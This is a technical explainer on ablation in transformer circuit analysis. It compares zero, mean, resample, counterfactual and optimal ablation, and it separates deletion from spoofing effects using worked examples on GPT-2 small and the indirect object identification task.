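# Ablation in Transformer Circuit Analysis: Deleting a Component's Information and Substituting Evidence for Another Input

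## What is replaced when a transformer component is ablated

In an ablation experiment, a researcher runs a trained neural network on an input, replaces the output of one internal part with another value, and records how the final answer changes. If the answer changes a great deal, the part presumably matters for the task. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists circuit discovery, attribution and the evaluation of unlearning among the kinds of work that use ablation to infer what a part contributes. The difficulty lies in the replacement value, because some value has to be there and the rest of the network computes with it.

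### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, each vector has 768 entries.

From there on the model mostly adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now usual description: at each token position there is a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector and to which every layer adds its results. A layer contains two sorts of part. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Both take the current sum as their input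 (in the field's jargon they "read" from the stream), compute something, and add a vector back. For one layer of GPT-2 small, at one position:

- stream after attention = stream before + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP block

After the twelfth layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

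Researchers usually ablate the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, though some ablate single neurons. Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of it in layer 9, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Any component can therefore directly affect any later one, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the model as a graph with connections between non-adjacent layers.

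Ablation cannot simply remove a head, because deleting the head's term from the residual stream's sum is the same as adding a vector of zeros, and zero is a value like any other. Suppose that along one direction of the stream a head contributes between 8 and 10, depending on the sentence. Training has adjusted the later weights to a contribution of about 9, so a contribution of 0 gives them a value the head never produces. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) raised this concern about their own first attempts in *Interpretability in the Wild*, noting that later parts of the model may depend on a component's average output as a kind of built-in constant. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, states that the transformer architecture has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation must write something in its place.

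### Replacing an output, everywhere or on one connection

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, supply a compact notation. Let M(x) be the model's prediction on input x, and A(x) the value that component A takes on that input. Then M_A(x, a) is the prediction when the experimenter sets A to a instead. The computation has three steps:

1. Run the model on x as usual up to component A.
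2. Discard A(x) and put a in its place.
3. Compute every later component afresh from its altered inputs, and return the final prediction.

If a equals A(x), the ablation changes nothing and M_A(x, a) = M(x). For a head in GPT-2 small, a is a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and the experimenter has to decide whether to overwrite one position or all of them. In step 3, the later components respond to the change in one term of their input, so the measured effect combines A's contribution with their response.

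Replacing A's output in the stream changes the input of every component downstream. An experimenter can instead ablate a single connection, from A to some later component B. To do this, they change only the sum that B receives, subtracting A(x) and adding a. All other components still receive A(x), although B's new output may affect them indirectly. If B is an attention head, it has three separate connections from A, because it uses its input to compute a query (what to look for), a key (what matches) and a value (the content to fetch). Ablating every connection that leaves A, with the same a, is equivalent to ablating A itself.

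Ablating a single connection between components can distinguish mechanisms that look identical when a component's entire output is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two arrangements of three components. In the first, A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B only reads A and turns the signal up or down. Replacing A's entire output affects C in both arrangements, but replacing it only on the connection from A to C has an effect only in the second. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that ablating a whole component affects so many pathways that it may have unintended side effects. Ablating individual connections requires more programming and computation.

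### A running case: indirect object identification

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the natural next word is "John", the indirect object. Predicting this word is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues introduced and studied in GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random places, objects and single-token names. A model can solve every prompt by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

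Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only about 80% accuracy for the same model. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because scoring the right name above the wrong one is easier than producing the right token out of the whole vocabulary.

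Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, attend mainly to the indirect object and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues labelled them 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero). Their role in IOI is fairly clear, so they should matter for the task if any components do, which makes them a useful check on any ablation method. IOI is also convenient because an experimenter can swap the names without changing the grammar.

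### Measuring the damage

Studies in this literature often use two measures of how the answer changes. One is the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here John minus Mary. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The average in GPT-2 small is 3.56, and on a prompt with exactly that value, "John" is about 35 times as probable as "Mary".

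KL divergence compares whole predictions. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability under the full model and q is its probability under the ablated model. The sum is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The two measures can disagree, as the following example with invented numbers shows. It counts all tokens other than the two names as a single outcome to keep the sum short.

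| | John | Mary | Any other token | Logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.22 | 0 |
| First ablation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Second ablation | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 3.22 | 0.15 |

For the first ablation the sum is 0.50 × log(0.50/0.30) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.10) + 0.48 × log(0.48/0.60), or about 0.26 − 0.03 − 0.11 = 0.12, using natural logarithms. This ablation damages the choice between the names, and it changes both measures. The second ablation halves the probability of both names. It might have removed a component that helps the model predict that some name comes next. The logit difference is unchanged, but the KL divergence is larger than for the first ablation.

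Neither the logit difference nor KL divergence is better in every case. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, since it isolates the choice under study, but they warn that it can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell. KL divergence misses less, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

Averaging the KL divergence over the task gives the quantity that Li and Janson call the ablation loss gap:

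Δ(M, A) = average over inputs x of KL( M(x) ‖ M_A(x, a) )

with a further average over a if the replacement is random. Three prompts with divergences of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 would have a gap of 0.10. The yardstick is the full model's own prediction, right or wrong, and this has consequences. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push against the correct name, and replacing their direct contribution to the output raises the logit difference. Scored by correct answers, a model without such heads looks improved. Under the ablation loss gap it has departed from the original, and no ablated model can ever do better than the original does. For someone who wants to explain the model as it is, and not to improve it, that seems the right way round.

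### Five values to put in its place

All of this leaves a open. Five choices cover most current practice:

- Zero ablation: a is a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: a is the average of A's output over a stated set of inputs, the reference distribution.
- Resample ablation: a is A's output on another input, drawn from the task independently of the current one.
- Counterfactual ablation: a is A's output on a prompt paired with the current one and differing in a few chosen tokens, such as the names.
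- Optimal ablation: a is the single constant that makes the ablation loss gap as small as possible.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda and Li and Subramani both use "resample ablation" for a value taken from a paired prompt, which is counterfactual ablation in the list above. The two procedures differ because a paired prompt shares most of its words with the current prompt, while an independently drawn one might not.

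### Something removed, or something false put in?

Ablation descends partly from lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit in behaviour after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce that behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws this comparison. Researchers were disabling units in artificial networks by the 1980s, and a main finding of that period, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), was that performance tends to decline gradually as the damage grows. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, dates the present wave of work to 2017 and 2018, when several groups began to force neurons on or off to see the effects. It credits a 2020 study of neurons and attention heads with making the approach popular. Wang and colleagues used the term "knockouts" to convey their aim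 of turning a component off and keeping everything else.

The other source of ablation methods is research on which inputs a model relies on. Li and Janson recount that experimenters in that field replaced the pixels of an image or the words of a text with zeros, averages, random noise or values from other examples. Most replacements used today come from that work, and so does a common objection to them. An image with a blank patch may resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the model's bad answer reflects the unfamiliar patch as much as the missing pixels.

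The lesion comparison obscures the fact that an ablated head still contributes a vector to the residual stream, which later components still use. Suppose a name mover head supplies "John" in the running example, and its output is replaced with the one it gives on a prompt whose answer is "Anna". The probability of "John" falls. This could be because information pointing to John has been removed or because information pointing to Anna has been added. Li and Janson named these two effects deletion and spoofing, and the ablation loss gap does not distinguish between them.

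A scale devised by Ahmad and colleagues shows how easily the second can happen. They paired true statements with false partners and looked at single directions inside the model, such as one neuron's output. On their scale, +1 is the value on the current prompt, −1 is the value on its partner, and 0 is the midpoint, which favors neither prompt. In an invented example, a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives −2 on the scale, well beyond the −1 that corresponds to the false partner. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives +2, which doubles the original signal.

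## How a replacement value deletes information and how it misleads

Li and Janson argue that the exact question behind an ablation is how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without the component. A replacement value that fits this question would remove everything the component contributed about the current input and add nothing of its own. Many replacement values do add something of their own, as zero did for the neuron above, and the measured damage can then overstate the component's importance.

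### Deletion and spoofing

Deletion removes information that the model would have used to tell one input from another, such as the name movers' evidence for "John". Li and Janson suggest that a model that handled this loss rationally would divide its probability among the answers that fit the remaining evidence. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it never runs the model with a whole head missing.

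Spoofing is harm done by the content of the replacement value. That content may carry information about a different input, so that the model answers as if it had received that input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt but inserts, at one layer and token position, the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the activation carried information that separates the two prompts. The experimenter intends this substitution, and it misleads only someone who takes the fall in the probability of "Rome" as a measure of how much the model depends on the component.

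The replacement value may also contradict what the other components carry, which puts the model in a state that no training input produced. Li and Janson expect this when the replacement comes from a prompt with different words in the same positions. For example, the prompt about Mary and John begins "When Mary", so its second token is "Mary", while a prompt in their conference slides begins "After lunch, Ash and Serena walked home", so its second token is "lunch". An early component's output at that position usually reflects the token there, so moving it from the lunch run to the Mary run gives the later layers one vector about lunch and the rest about Mary.

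Deletion and spoofing usually come together, since inserting the Eiffel Tower activation also overwrites the Colosseum one.

Researchers who study input features call the objection about blank image patches the out-of-distribution problem. Li and Janson find that description too imprecise for internal components. The outputs of a network's components nearly determine one another (one can usually recover a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer), so almost any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Some of these combinations are harmless, because the later components respond to the replacement exactly as they would to the original, and there is no spoofing. Spoofing can also happen when every internal state is ordinary. Suppose an experimenter replaces the whole residual stream after layer 5, at every position, with the stream from another prompt of the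 same length whose answer is "Anna". The rest of the computation is then identical to a normal run on that other prompt, so the model answers "Anna".

### Total and partial ablation

An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input, and so carries no information about it. Zeros, the mean and the optimal constant qualify because they are the same for every input. Resample ablation also qualifies because the experimenter takes the value from another input, drawn independently of the current one.

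An ablation is partial if the replacement depends on the current input. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the paired prompt keeps most of the current prompt's words. Adding random noise to A(x) is also partial because it obscures the original value without erasing it.

A mean may not be fully independent of the input when prompts differ in length, as IOI prompts do. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, then pool all later positions into one mean. Without pooling, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would therefore identify it.

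Every total ablation of a component deletes all the information its output carries about the current input. So if zeroing a head raises the loss more than replacing its output with the mean does, the difference must come from spoofing. For the same reason, the total ablation with the smallest loss comes closest to measuring the effect of deletion alone, and the optimal constant always attains that minimum.

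A similar argument applies to partial ablations such as counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation removes no more information than the optimal constant does, yet it increases loss more on IOI, and Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing accounts for most of the loss. The average loss across the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small supports them, since it is 0.0296 for counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 for the optimal constant. But for the median component, the optimal constant's loss is 89% of the loss from counterfactual ablation, which fits their claim less well. The excess in the average must therefore come largely from a minority of components.

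### A classifier with two possible inputs

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x', and two labels. Its output depends entirely on component A. It assigns probability 1 to the first label on x and to the second label on x'.

Without the information from A, the sensible prediction is (0.5, 0.5). On input x, its KL divergence from the full model's prediction is 1 × log(1/0.5) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69 nats. The paper gives the loss as log 0.5, which has the wrong sign, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. If the experimenter instead inserts A(x') during a run on x, the model assigns probability 0 to the correct label, so the loss is log(1/0), which is infinite.

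Language models do not output exact zeros in this way, so suppose instead that the full model gives the correct label 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01. The losses are now finite:

| Replacement for A | Probability of correct label | KL divergence (nats) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0.99 | 0 | 4.60 |
| A value that makes the model hedge | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| The other input's value | 0.01 | 4.50 | −4.60 |
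| A random draw from the two values | 0.99 or 0.01 | 2.25 on average | 0 on average |

The hedged prediction gives a KL divergence of 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64. The other input's value gives 0.99 × log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.99) = 4.50, about seven times as much. A random draw gives the right value half the time, when the divergence is zero, so its average is half of 4.50, or 2.25.

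Always inserting the other input's value is a partial ablation that deletes no information about the input. The replacement is always wrong, so it still identifies the current input perfectly, and an observer who knew about the swap could reverse it and recover every answer. The whole loss of 4.50 therefore comes from spoofing.

The loss also depends on the order of the two predictions in the KL divergence. Li and Janson put the full model's prediction first, which makes the loss large when the ablated model gives almost no probability to an answer to which the full model gives high probability. With the order reversed, the loss would be 1.61 for the hedge and still 4.50 for the other input's value, so the ratio would shrink from seven to less than three.

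### Why the average logit difference can hide spoofing

In the table, the hedge and the random draw have the same average logit difference, 0. But with the random draw, the model is 99% confident in one answer on every prompt, and that answer is wrong on half of them. A researcher who resampled A and reported only the average might wrongly conclude that the model was undecided on each prompt.

The average hides this because a lucky draw gives a logit difference of +4.60 and an unlucky one gives −4.60, which cancel. KL divergence doesn't cancel in this way, because a lucky draw lowers it by 0.64 nats compared with hedging, while an unlucky one raises it by 3.87. If the logit difference changes linearly with A's value, its average under resample ablation equals its value under mean ablation. The average logit difference then can't distinguish the two methods, no matter how differently the model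 behaves on single prompts.

We can keep the logit difference and solve the problem by looking at individual prompts. A histogram of the logit differences after ablation would have one spike at 0 for the hedge and two spikes, at +4.60 and −4.60, for the random draw. Squaring each prompt's change before averaging also works, giving a mean of 21.1 for the hedge and 42.2 for the random draw.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use squared changes in this way to compare two interventions on the same component: replacing its output with its output from another prompt, and setting its output to zero. To put both on one scale, they divide the mean squared change in the logit difference by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. If the inserted output does more damage than zero, they classify the component as a channel for content. If zero does more damage, they conclude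 that later computation depends on something from the component to run properly, whatever the prompt.

Their leading example is the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, ablated at the final token position. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model ranks "Yahoo" first, but "Yahoo" falls to rank 95 when they replace the block's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Across 500 pairs of factual prompts, the block scores 2.31 times as high when its output is replaced with one from another prompt as when it is replaced with zeros. Zero ablation ranks the block ninth among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers, while Guo and colleagues' method ranks it first.

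Each factual prompt combines a subject, such as a company, with a relation, such as "is owned by". In a further experiment, the damage score was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both, 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation. The block's output at the final position therefore seems to carry mostly the relation. If so, the Yahoo run combines the subject of one prompt with the relation of another, and the model may be answering where Yahoo! Tech can be found. That would be a third prompt, so in practice a contradiction between components can be hard to distinguish from evidence for another input.

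These results are good evidence that a component can matter little under one replacement and a great deal under another. They do not separate deletion from spoofing, because zero ablation can also cause spoofing. Guo and colleagues describe zero ablation as only one form of deletion, and they describe their contrast as a comparison between interventions. They also choose each inserted output from prompts with a similar logit difference and similar contributions from each layer, which makes the insertion a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms.

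### Splitting the loss into two parts

The ablation loss gap splits exactly into a deletion part and a spoofing part in the idealised case where the model's output depends only on A, as in the two-input classifier. Let p_i be the full model's prediction on input i, and let q be the average of these predictions over the task. A model with information about the task but none about the current input could do no better than to predict q every time.

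Now replace A with a constant r. Since nothing else influences the output, the model makes the same prediction, p_r, on every input. The derivation takes three steps:

1. For one input, the loss is KL(p_i ‖ p_r), which is the sum over all answers y of p_i(y) × log(p_i(y)/p_r(y)).
2. The ratio p_i/p_r equals (p_i/q) × (q/p_r), so the logarithm splits in two. The loss becomes KL(p_i ‖ q) plus the sum over y of p_i(y) × log(q(y)/p_r(y)).
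3. Average over inputs. In the second sum the logarithm is the same for every input, so averaging only turns p_i(y) into q(y), and the sum becomes KL(q ‖ p_r).

The result is:

average of KL(p_i ‖ p_r) = average of KL(p_i ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p_r)

The first term on the right, the deletion part, is the loss from replacing every prediction with the best uninformed one. It does not depend on r, so it is the same for every total ablation. The second term, the spoofing part, is the distance between that uninformed prediction and the model's output when A is r. It is zero if p_r equals q and positive otherwise. For resample ablation, one averages the second term over the possible draws. In the softened two-input example, the random draw's 2.25 nats split into 0.64 for deletion and 1.61 for spoofing.

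The identity is standard in information theory. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) proves it under the name "compensation identity", and *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) calls a version of it the "golden formula". In that version, the first term is the mutual information between input and answer, which measures how much, on average, learning the input reduces uncertainty about an answer drawn from the model's prediction. The Indian Institute of Science's *lecture 25* compares q to a centre of gravity, because no other distribution has a smaller average KL divergence from the p_i.

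The spoofing part can be zero only if some value of A makes the model predict q. A yes-or-no model whose output varies smoothly with A always has such a value, because q lies between predictions the model makes. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, and a single head may have no value that produces q. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value may convey at least weak information. In that case, even the best constant misleads the model somewhat.

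Training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero, can teach the later layers to treat zero as a sign that a component carries no information. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately, but they see two drawbacks. The retrained model is no longer the one the researcher wanted to explain, and dropout encourages redundant copies of the same computation, which make it harder to tell what each component does.

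### Four replacements for one component

A small invented model shows how much the methods can differ. Component A is 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the model answers yes with probability sigmoid(10A − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the full model, this probability is 0.119 when A is 0 and 0.9997 when A is 1, so the average prediction q gives yes a probability of 0.559.

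| Replacement | Value of A | Probability of yes | Deletion (nats) | Spoofing (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 0.224 | 0.559 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.119 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 | 0.119 or 0.9997 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 2.20 |

(The mean's parts add up to 1.19 before rounding.) All four replacements delete the same 0.50 nats, but the largest total is more than four times the smallest. Under resample ablation, more than three quarters of the measured loss comes from spoofing.

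Zero is a value that A can take, so zeroing A is the same as always inserting the value from an input with A = 0. This does no damage on half of the inputs and 2.12 nats of damage on the other half. The mean, 0.5, is a value that A never takes. It lies midway between A's two real values, but the model's prediction there is far from midway between its predictions for those values, because the sigmoid has already risen most of the way to 1. Resampling does the most damage because it sometimes inserts a 1 on an input with A = 0. The full model gives "no" a probability of 0.88 on such an input, while the ablated model gives it 0.0003.

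The ranking depends on the model's details. If the formula is sigmoid(10A − 5), the mean produces exactly the average prediction and raises the loss by 0.65 nats, the same as the optimal constant. Zero and resample ablation both raise it by 2.47 nats. Neither version supports a general rule about which method misleads least, except that no total ablation can do better than the optimal constant.

The average logit difference does not distinguish the four replacements in the table. If we count the full model's likelier answer as correct, the average is 5 before ablation and 0 under every replacement. The optimal constant gives a difference of +0.24 on inputs with A = 1 and −0.24 on the others, while the mean gives +3 and −3.

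### When other components also carry information

In a transformer, other heads and MLP blocks still respond to the current input after an experimenter fixes A at r, so the ablated model makes different predictions on different inputs. The third step of the derivation requires p_r to be the same for all inputs, so the simple split fails.

To repair the algebra, we can group together inputs that give the remaining components the same values. Within each group, the ablated model again makes a single prediction, and the identity holds with the group's own average in place of q. The deletion part becomes conditional mutual information, the information A adds to what the other components already supply. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) finds the same quantity when measuring what an input feature adds to an optimal model that already has other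 features.

The repaired version is much less useful for measuring deletion. The same constant must be used for every group, and a value that makes the model hedge correctly in one group may mislead it in another. The remaining components also nearly determine A, so most groups contain only inputs on which A has almost the same value. The conditional mutual information is then close to zero even for a component the model relies on heavily, because an ideal observer could reconstruct its output from the others, though the model's later layers may be unable to.

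In another invented example, components A and B carry the same information. Each adds 2.30 to the logit difference between yes and no on one input and subtracts 2.30 on the other, so together they give the correct answer a probability of 0.99.

- Replacing A with 0, the best constant here, leaves B's contribution alone. The correct answer keeps a probability of 0.91, and the loss is 0.06 nats. B still identifies the input perfectly, so an information count records no deletion at all. In the everyday sense, the model has lost half of its evidence.
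- Replacing A with its value on the other input sets A against B. The two contributions cancel, the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), and the loss is 0.64 nats.

The second prediction is identical to the hedge in the two-input classifier, but it occurs because two components contradict each other. No information about the input is missing. A hedged answer is therefore weak evidence that an ablation has only deleted information.

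When several components carry the same signal, deleting one can make it look dispensable, while spoofing it can make it look decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model with this redundancy, that inserting one component's value from another input can flip the model's decision even though removing any one component does not. Suppose three components each contribute +1 on the current input and −3 on another, and the model answers yes when the sum is positive. Setting one of them to zero lowers the sum from 3 to 2, so the answer is still yes. Inserting one value from the other input lowers the sum from 3 to −1, so the answer becomes no. The proof covers removal by editing the model's weights, but the same redundancy affects ablations of outputs.

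A comparison between total ablations remains valid even where the exact split fails. Neither replacement depends on the input, so both give the model the same amount of information about it. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above the optimal constant's to spoofing. In the example with A and B, drawing A's value at random from the two inputs raises the loss by 0.32 nats on average. This is 0.26 nats more than with the best constant, and all of that excess is spoofing. The remaining 0.06 nats could be deletion, spoofing or a mixture, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

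## Zero and mean ablation: replacing an output with a fixed value

Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace a component's output with a fixed value, so they delete the same information about the input. Their results can still differ widely because zero ablation also removes the part of the output that is constant across inputs, while mean ablation keeps it.

### The constant part and the varying part

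Let μ be component A's average output over a reference distribution. Its output on any input x is then

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

where δ(x) is the deviation from the average on that input. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this split to compare the two methods. Mean ablation takes δ(x) out of the residual stream, while zero ablation takes out both δ(x) and μ. For the head that contributes between 8 and 10 along some direction, μ is about 9 and δ(x) lies between −1 and 1. Mean ablation therefore moves the contribution by at most 1, and zero ablation moves it by at least 8.

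Part of μ can be read from the model's weights. A head in GPT-2 computes a value vector for each token it can attend to, and every value vector includes the same learned bias vector. The head then averages the value vectors using attention weights that add up to 1, so the average always contains the full bias. The head therefore adds the same constant to the stream on every input, wherever it attends.

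Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose we move the bias out of the head by adding its contribution to the layer's own bias. The model's predictions stay exactly the same on every text. But zeroing the head removes this constant contribution from the original model and leaves it in the edited one, so the two models can get different scores under zero ablation. Mean ablation gives them the same score.

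How far μ lies from zero varies between components. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted how often each attention neuron (one number in a head's output) takes each value. Most of the neurons centre on zero, where zero and mean ablation are nearly the same, but a minority do not. The distribution for one neuron in the language model RoBERTa has two peaks, neither at zero. For a neuron like that, the mean can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

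### Where the value goes in an attention head

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each token position. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by the output projection matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. To zero one head, the experimenter sets its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

The experimenter could instead compute the head's own 768-number contribution after the projection and replace that. Because the projection is linear, both methods give the same result for zero and mean ablation. Li and Janson use the 64 numbers, partly to save memory.

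Zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers that come out of the projection, however, is a mistake, because the matrix has already mixed the heads together. This removes a slice of all 12 heads' combined output and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. GPT-2 small received four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both ways and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

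The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap. The faulty version is easy to write by accident because the most obvious place to intervene in the code is the output of the whole attention block. A published head ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which activations were set to zero.

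A second decision is whether to use a separate mean for each token position. Li and Janson do, averaging over 20,000 prompts, which allows for the possibility that a head behaves quite differently at the start and end of a sentence. A single mean for all positions would erase the positional information in the head's output, even though that information doesn't distinguish one prompt from another.

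Li and Janson don't apply zero ablation at the first position. They put the same padding token at the start of every prompt, so a head's output there can't depend on the prompt, which means δ(x) is zero and the whole output is μ. Zeroing that output would delete no information about the prompt, but it could disrupt later heads. These heads often attend to the first position when nothing else in the text is relevant to them, because their attention weights have to add up to 1. Mean ablation with a separate mean for each position doesn't need this exception, since the mean at the first position is the original value.

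### How many prompts go into the mean

An experimenter has to estimate μ from a sample of prompts. If the current prompt is one of the n prompts in the sample, the estimate includes 1/n of its deviation δ(x), so the ablated model still receives that fraction of the signal the experimenter wanted to remove. This leak is negligible with 20,000 prompts, but with seven, a seventh of the signal remains. At the end of the longest prompt, the unpooled mean has n = 1, so the whole signal remains.

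Leaving the current prompt out of the sample stops this leak, but the deviations of the n sampled prompts still don't cancel exactly. The estimate therefore typically differs from μ by 1/√n of a typical deviation, which is 38% for seven prompts and 0.7% for 20,000. This error carries evidence about the sampled prompts, such as a faint signal for the names they contain, so ablating with a mean over a few prompts is partly a resample ablation.

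Miller and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template in their IOI work, and that their circuit's score rises steadily as the sample grows.

### Which prompts go into the mean

What counts as constant depends on the reference distribution. For the IOI task, the experimenter could, for example, average over IOI prompts or over ordinary text. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts that use the IOI templates with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice in these prompts, so they have no correct answer.

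The table sets out what should happen, by this reasoning, to three pieces of information that a component might carry on an IOI prompt.

| Information in the output | Zero | Mean over ordinary text | Mean over three-name prompts | Mean over IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | Removed | Mostly removed | Kept | Kept |
| Some name occurs twice | Removed | Mostly removed | Replaced by its opposite | Kept |
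| Which name occurs twice | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The second row matters most in practice. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a head that signals only that a name repeats gives the same output on all of them. Averaging over IOI prompts preserves that signal, so the head looks useless. Averaging over three-name prompts makes the head signal that no name occurs twice, which is false of the current prompt. The replacement is still a constant and the ablation is still total, but it can spoof a signal as well as delete information. Experimenters who want to find such heads have good reason to accept this, as long as they don't attribute the whole loss to missing information.

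### Dropout and the meaning of zero

Later layers train on the outputs that heads actually produce, which does not teach them to treat zero as the absence of a signal. Dropout could teach them this, as the previous section explained, but only if it removed whole components. Ordinary dropout removes single numbers independently. At a rate of 10%, the chance that it removes all 64 of a head's numbers at one position is 0.1 to the power of 64, so in practice the model never trains on a missing head. Ordinary dropout during training therefore does not justify zeroing a model's heads.

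If the developers did drop whole heads at random, any constant that the rest of the model relied on would probably move into biases or other components, where it would be available more reliably. Zero would then be a neutral replacement, but the experiment would measure an effect that training had already reduced. Li and Janson point out that the training objective in such a model includes the loss with components missing, so training improves performance under zero ablation. A low score could therefore mean either that the head does little or that the model was trained to work without it.

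### When the mean is the best constant

There is a mathematical case for the mean, which Li and Janson set out before arguing that it rarely applies to language models. Suppose that everything after component A is linear, so that the output is W × A(x) + b, and that the loss is the squared distance between the ablated output and the original one. Replacing A(x) with a constant a then gives:

1. The error on input x is W × (a − A(x)), because b cancels.
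2. Since A(x) = μ + δ(x), this error equals W × (a − μ) − W × δ(x).
3. Squaring and averaging over inputs removes the cross term, because δ(x) averages to zero.

What remains is

average loss = average of |W δ(x)|² + |W (a − μ)|²

The first term does not depend on a, so the error from losing the varying part is unavoidable. The second term is the error from choosing a constant other than the mean, and it is zero only when a has the same effect on the output as μ.

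The formula also shows that zero ablation adds |W μ|² to the error from mean ablation. Suppose W is 1 and the head that contributes between 8 and 10 takes the values 8, 9 and 10 equally often. Mean ablation gives an error of 0.67. Zero ablation gives 0.67 + 81 = 81.67, more than 120 times as much, and the additional 81 is unrelated to what the head conveys about the input.

The result depends on three assumptions, and a transformer can violate each of them.

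Mean ablation can mislead when the later computation is not linear. Suppose A is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, and a later MLP block outputs the absolute value of A, which is 1 on every input. Replacing A with its mean, 0, changes the block's output to 0 everywhere, while replacing it with 1 changes nothing. Mean ablation would make this component look important even though the variation in its output has no effect on the answer. If A's values were −10 and +10, the squared error under mean ablation would be 100, while the best constant would still give zero error. Li and Janson state the general point that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

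The loss may not be squared error. This is why the mean was not the best constant in the previous section's model with probability sigmoid(10A − 2), even though the logit is linear in A.

Li and Janson allow W to vary between inputs, as long as it is independent of A's value. But the effect of A may depend on the same features of the input as A itself. Suppose A is 0 or 1 equally often, and a later head passes its value on only when it is 1. Replacing A with 1 everywhere reproduces the full model exactly, whereas replacing it with its mean, 0.5, halves the signal whenever the later head uses it. This kind of dependence may be common in real models, because the text that determines a head's output also determines how strongly later heads attend to it.

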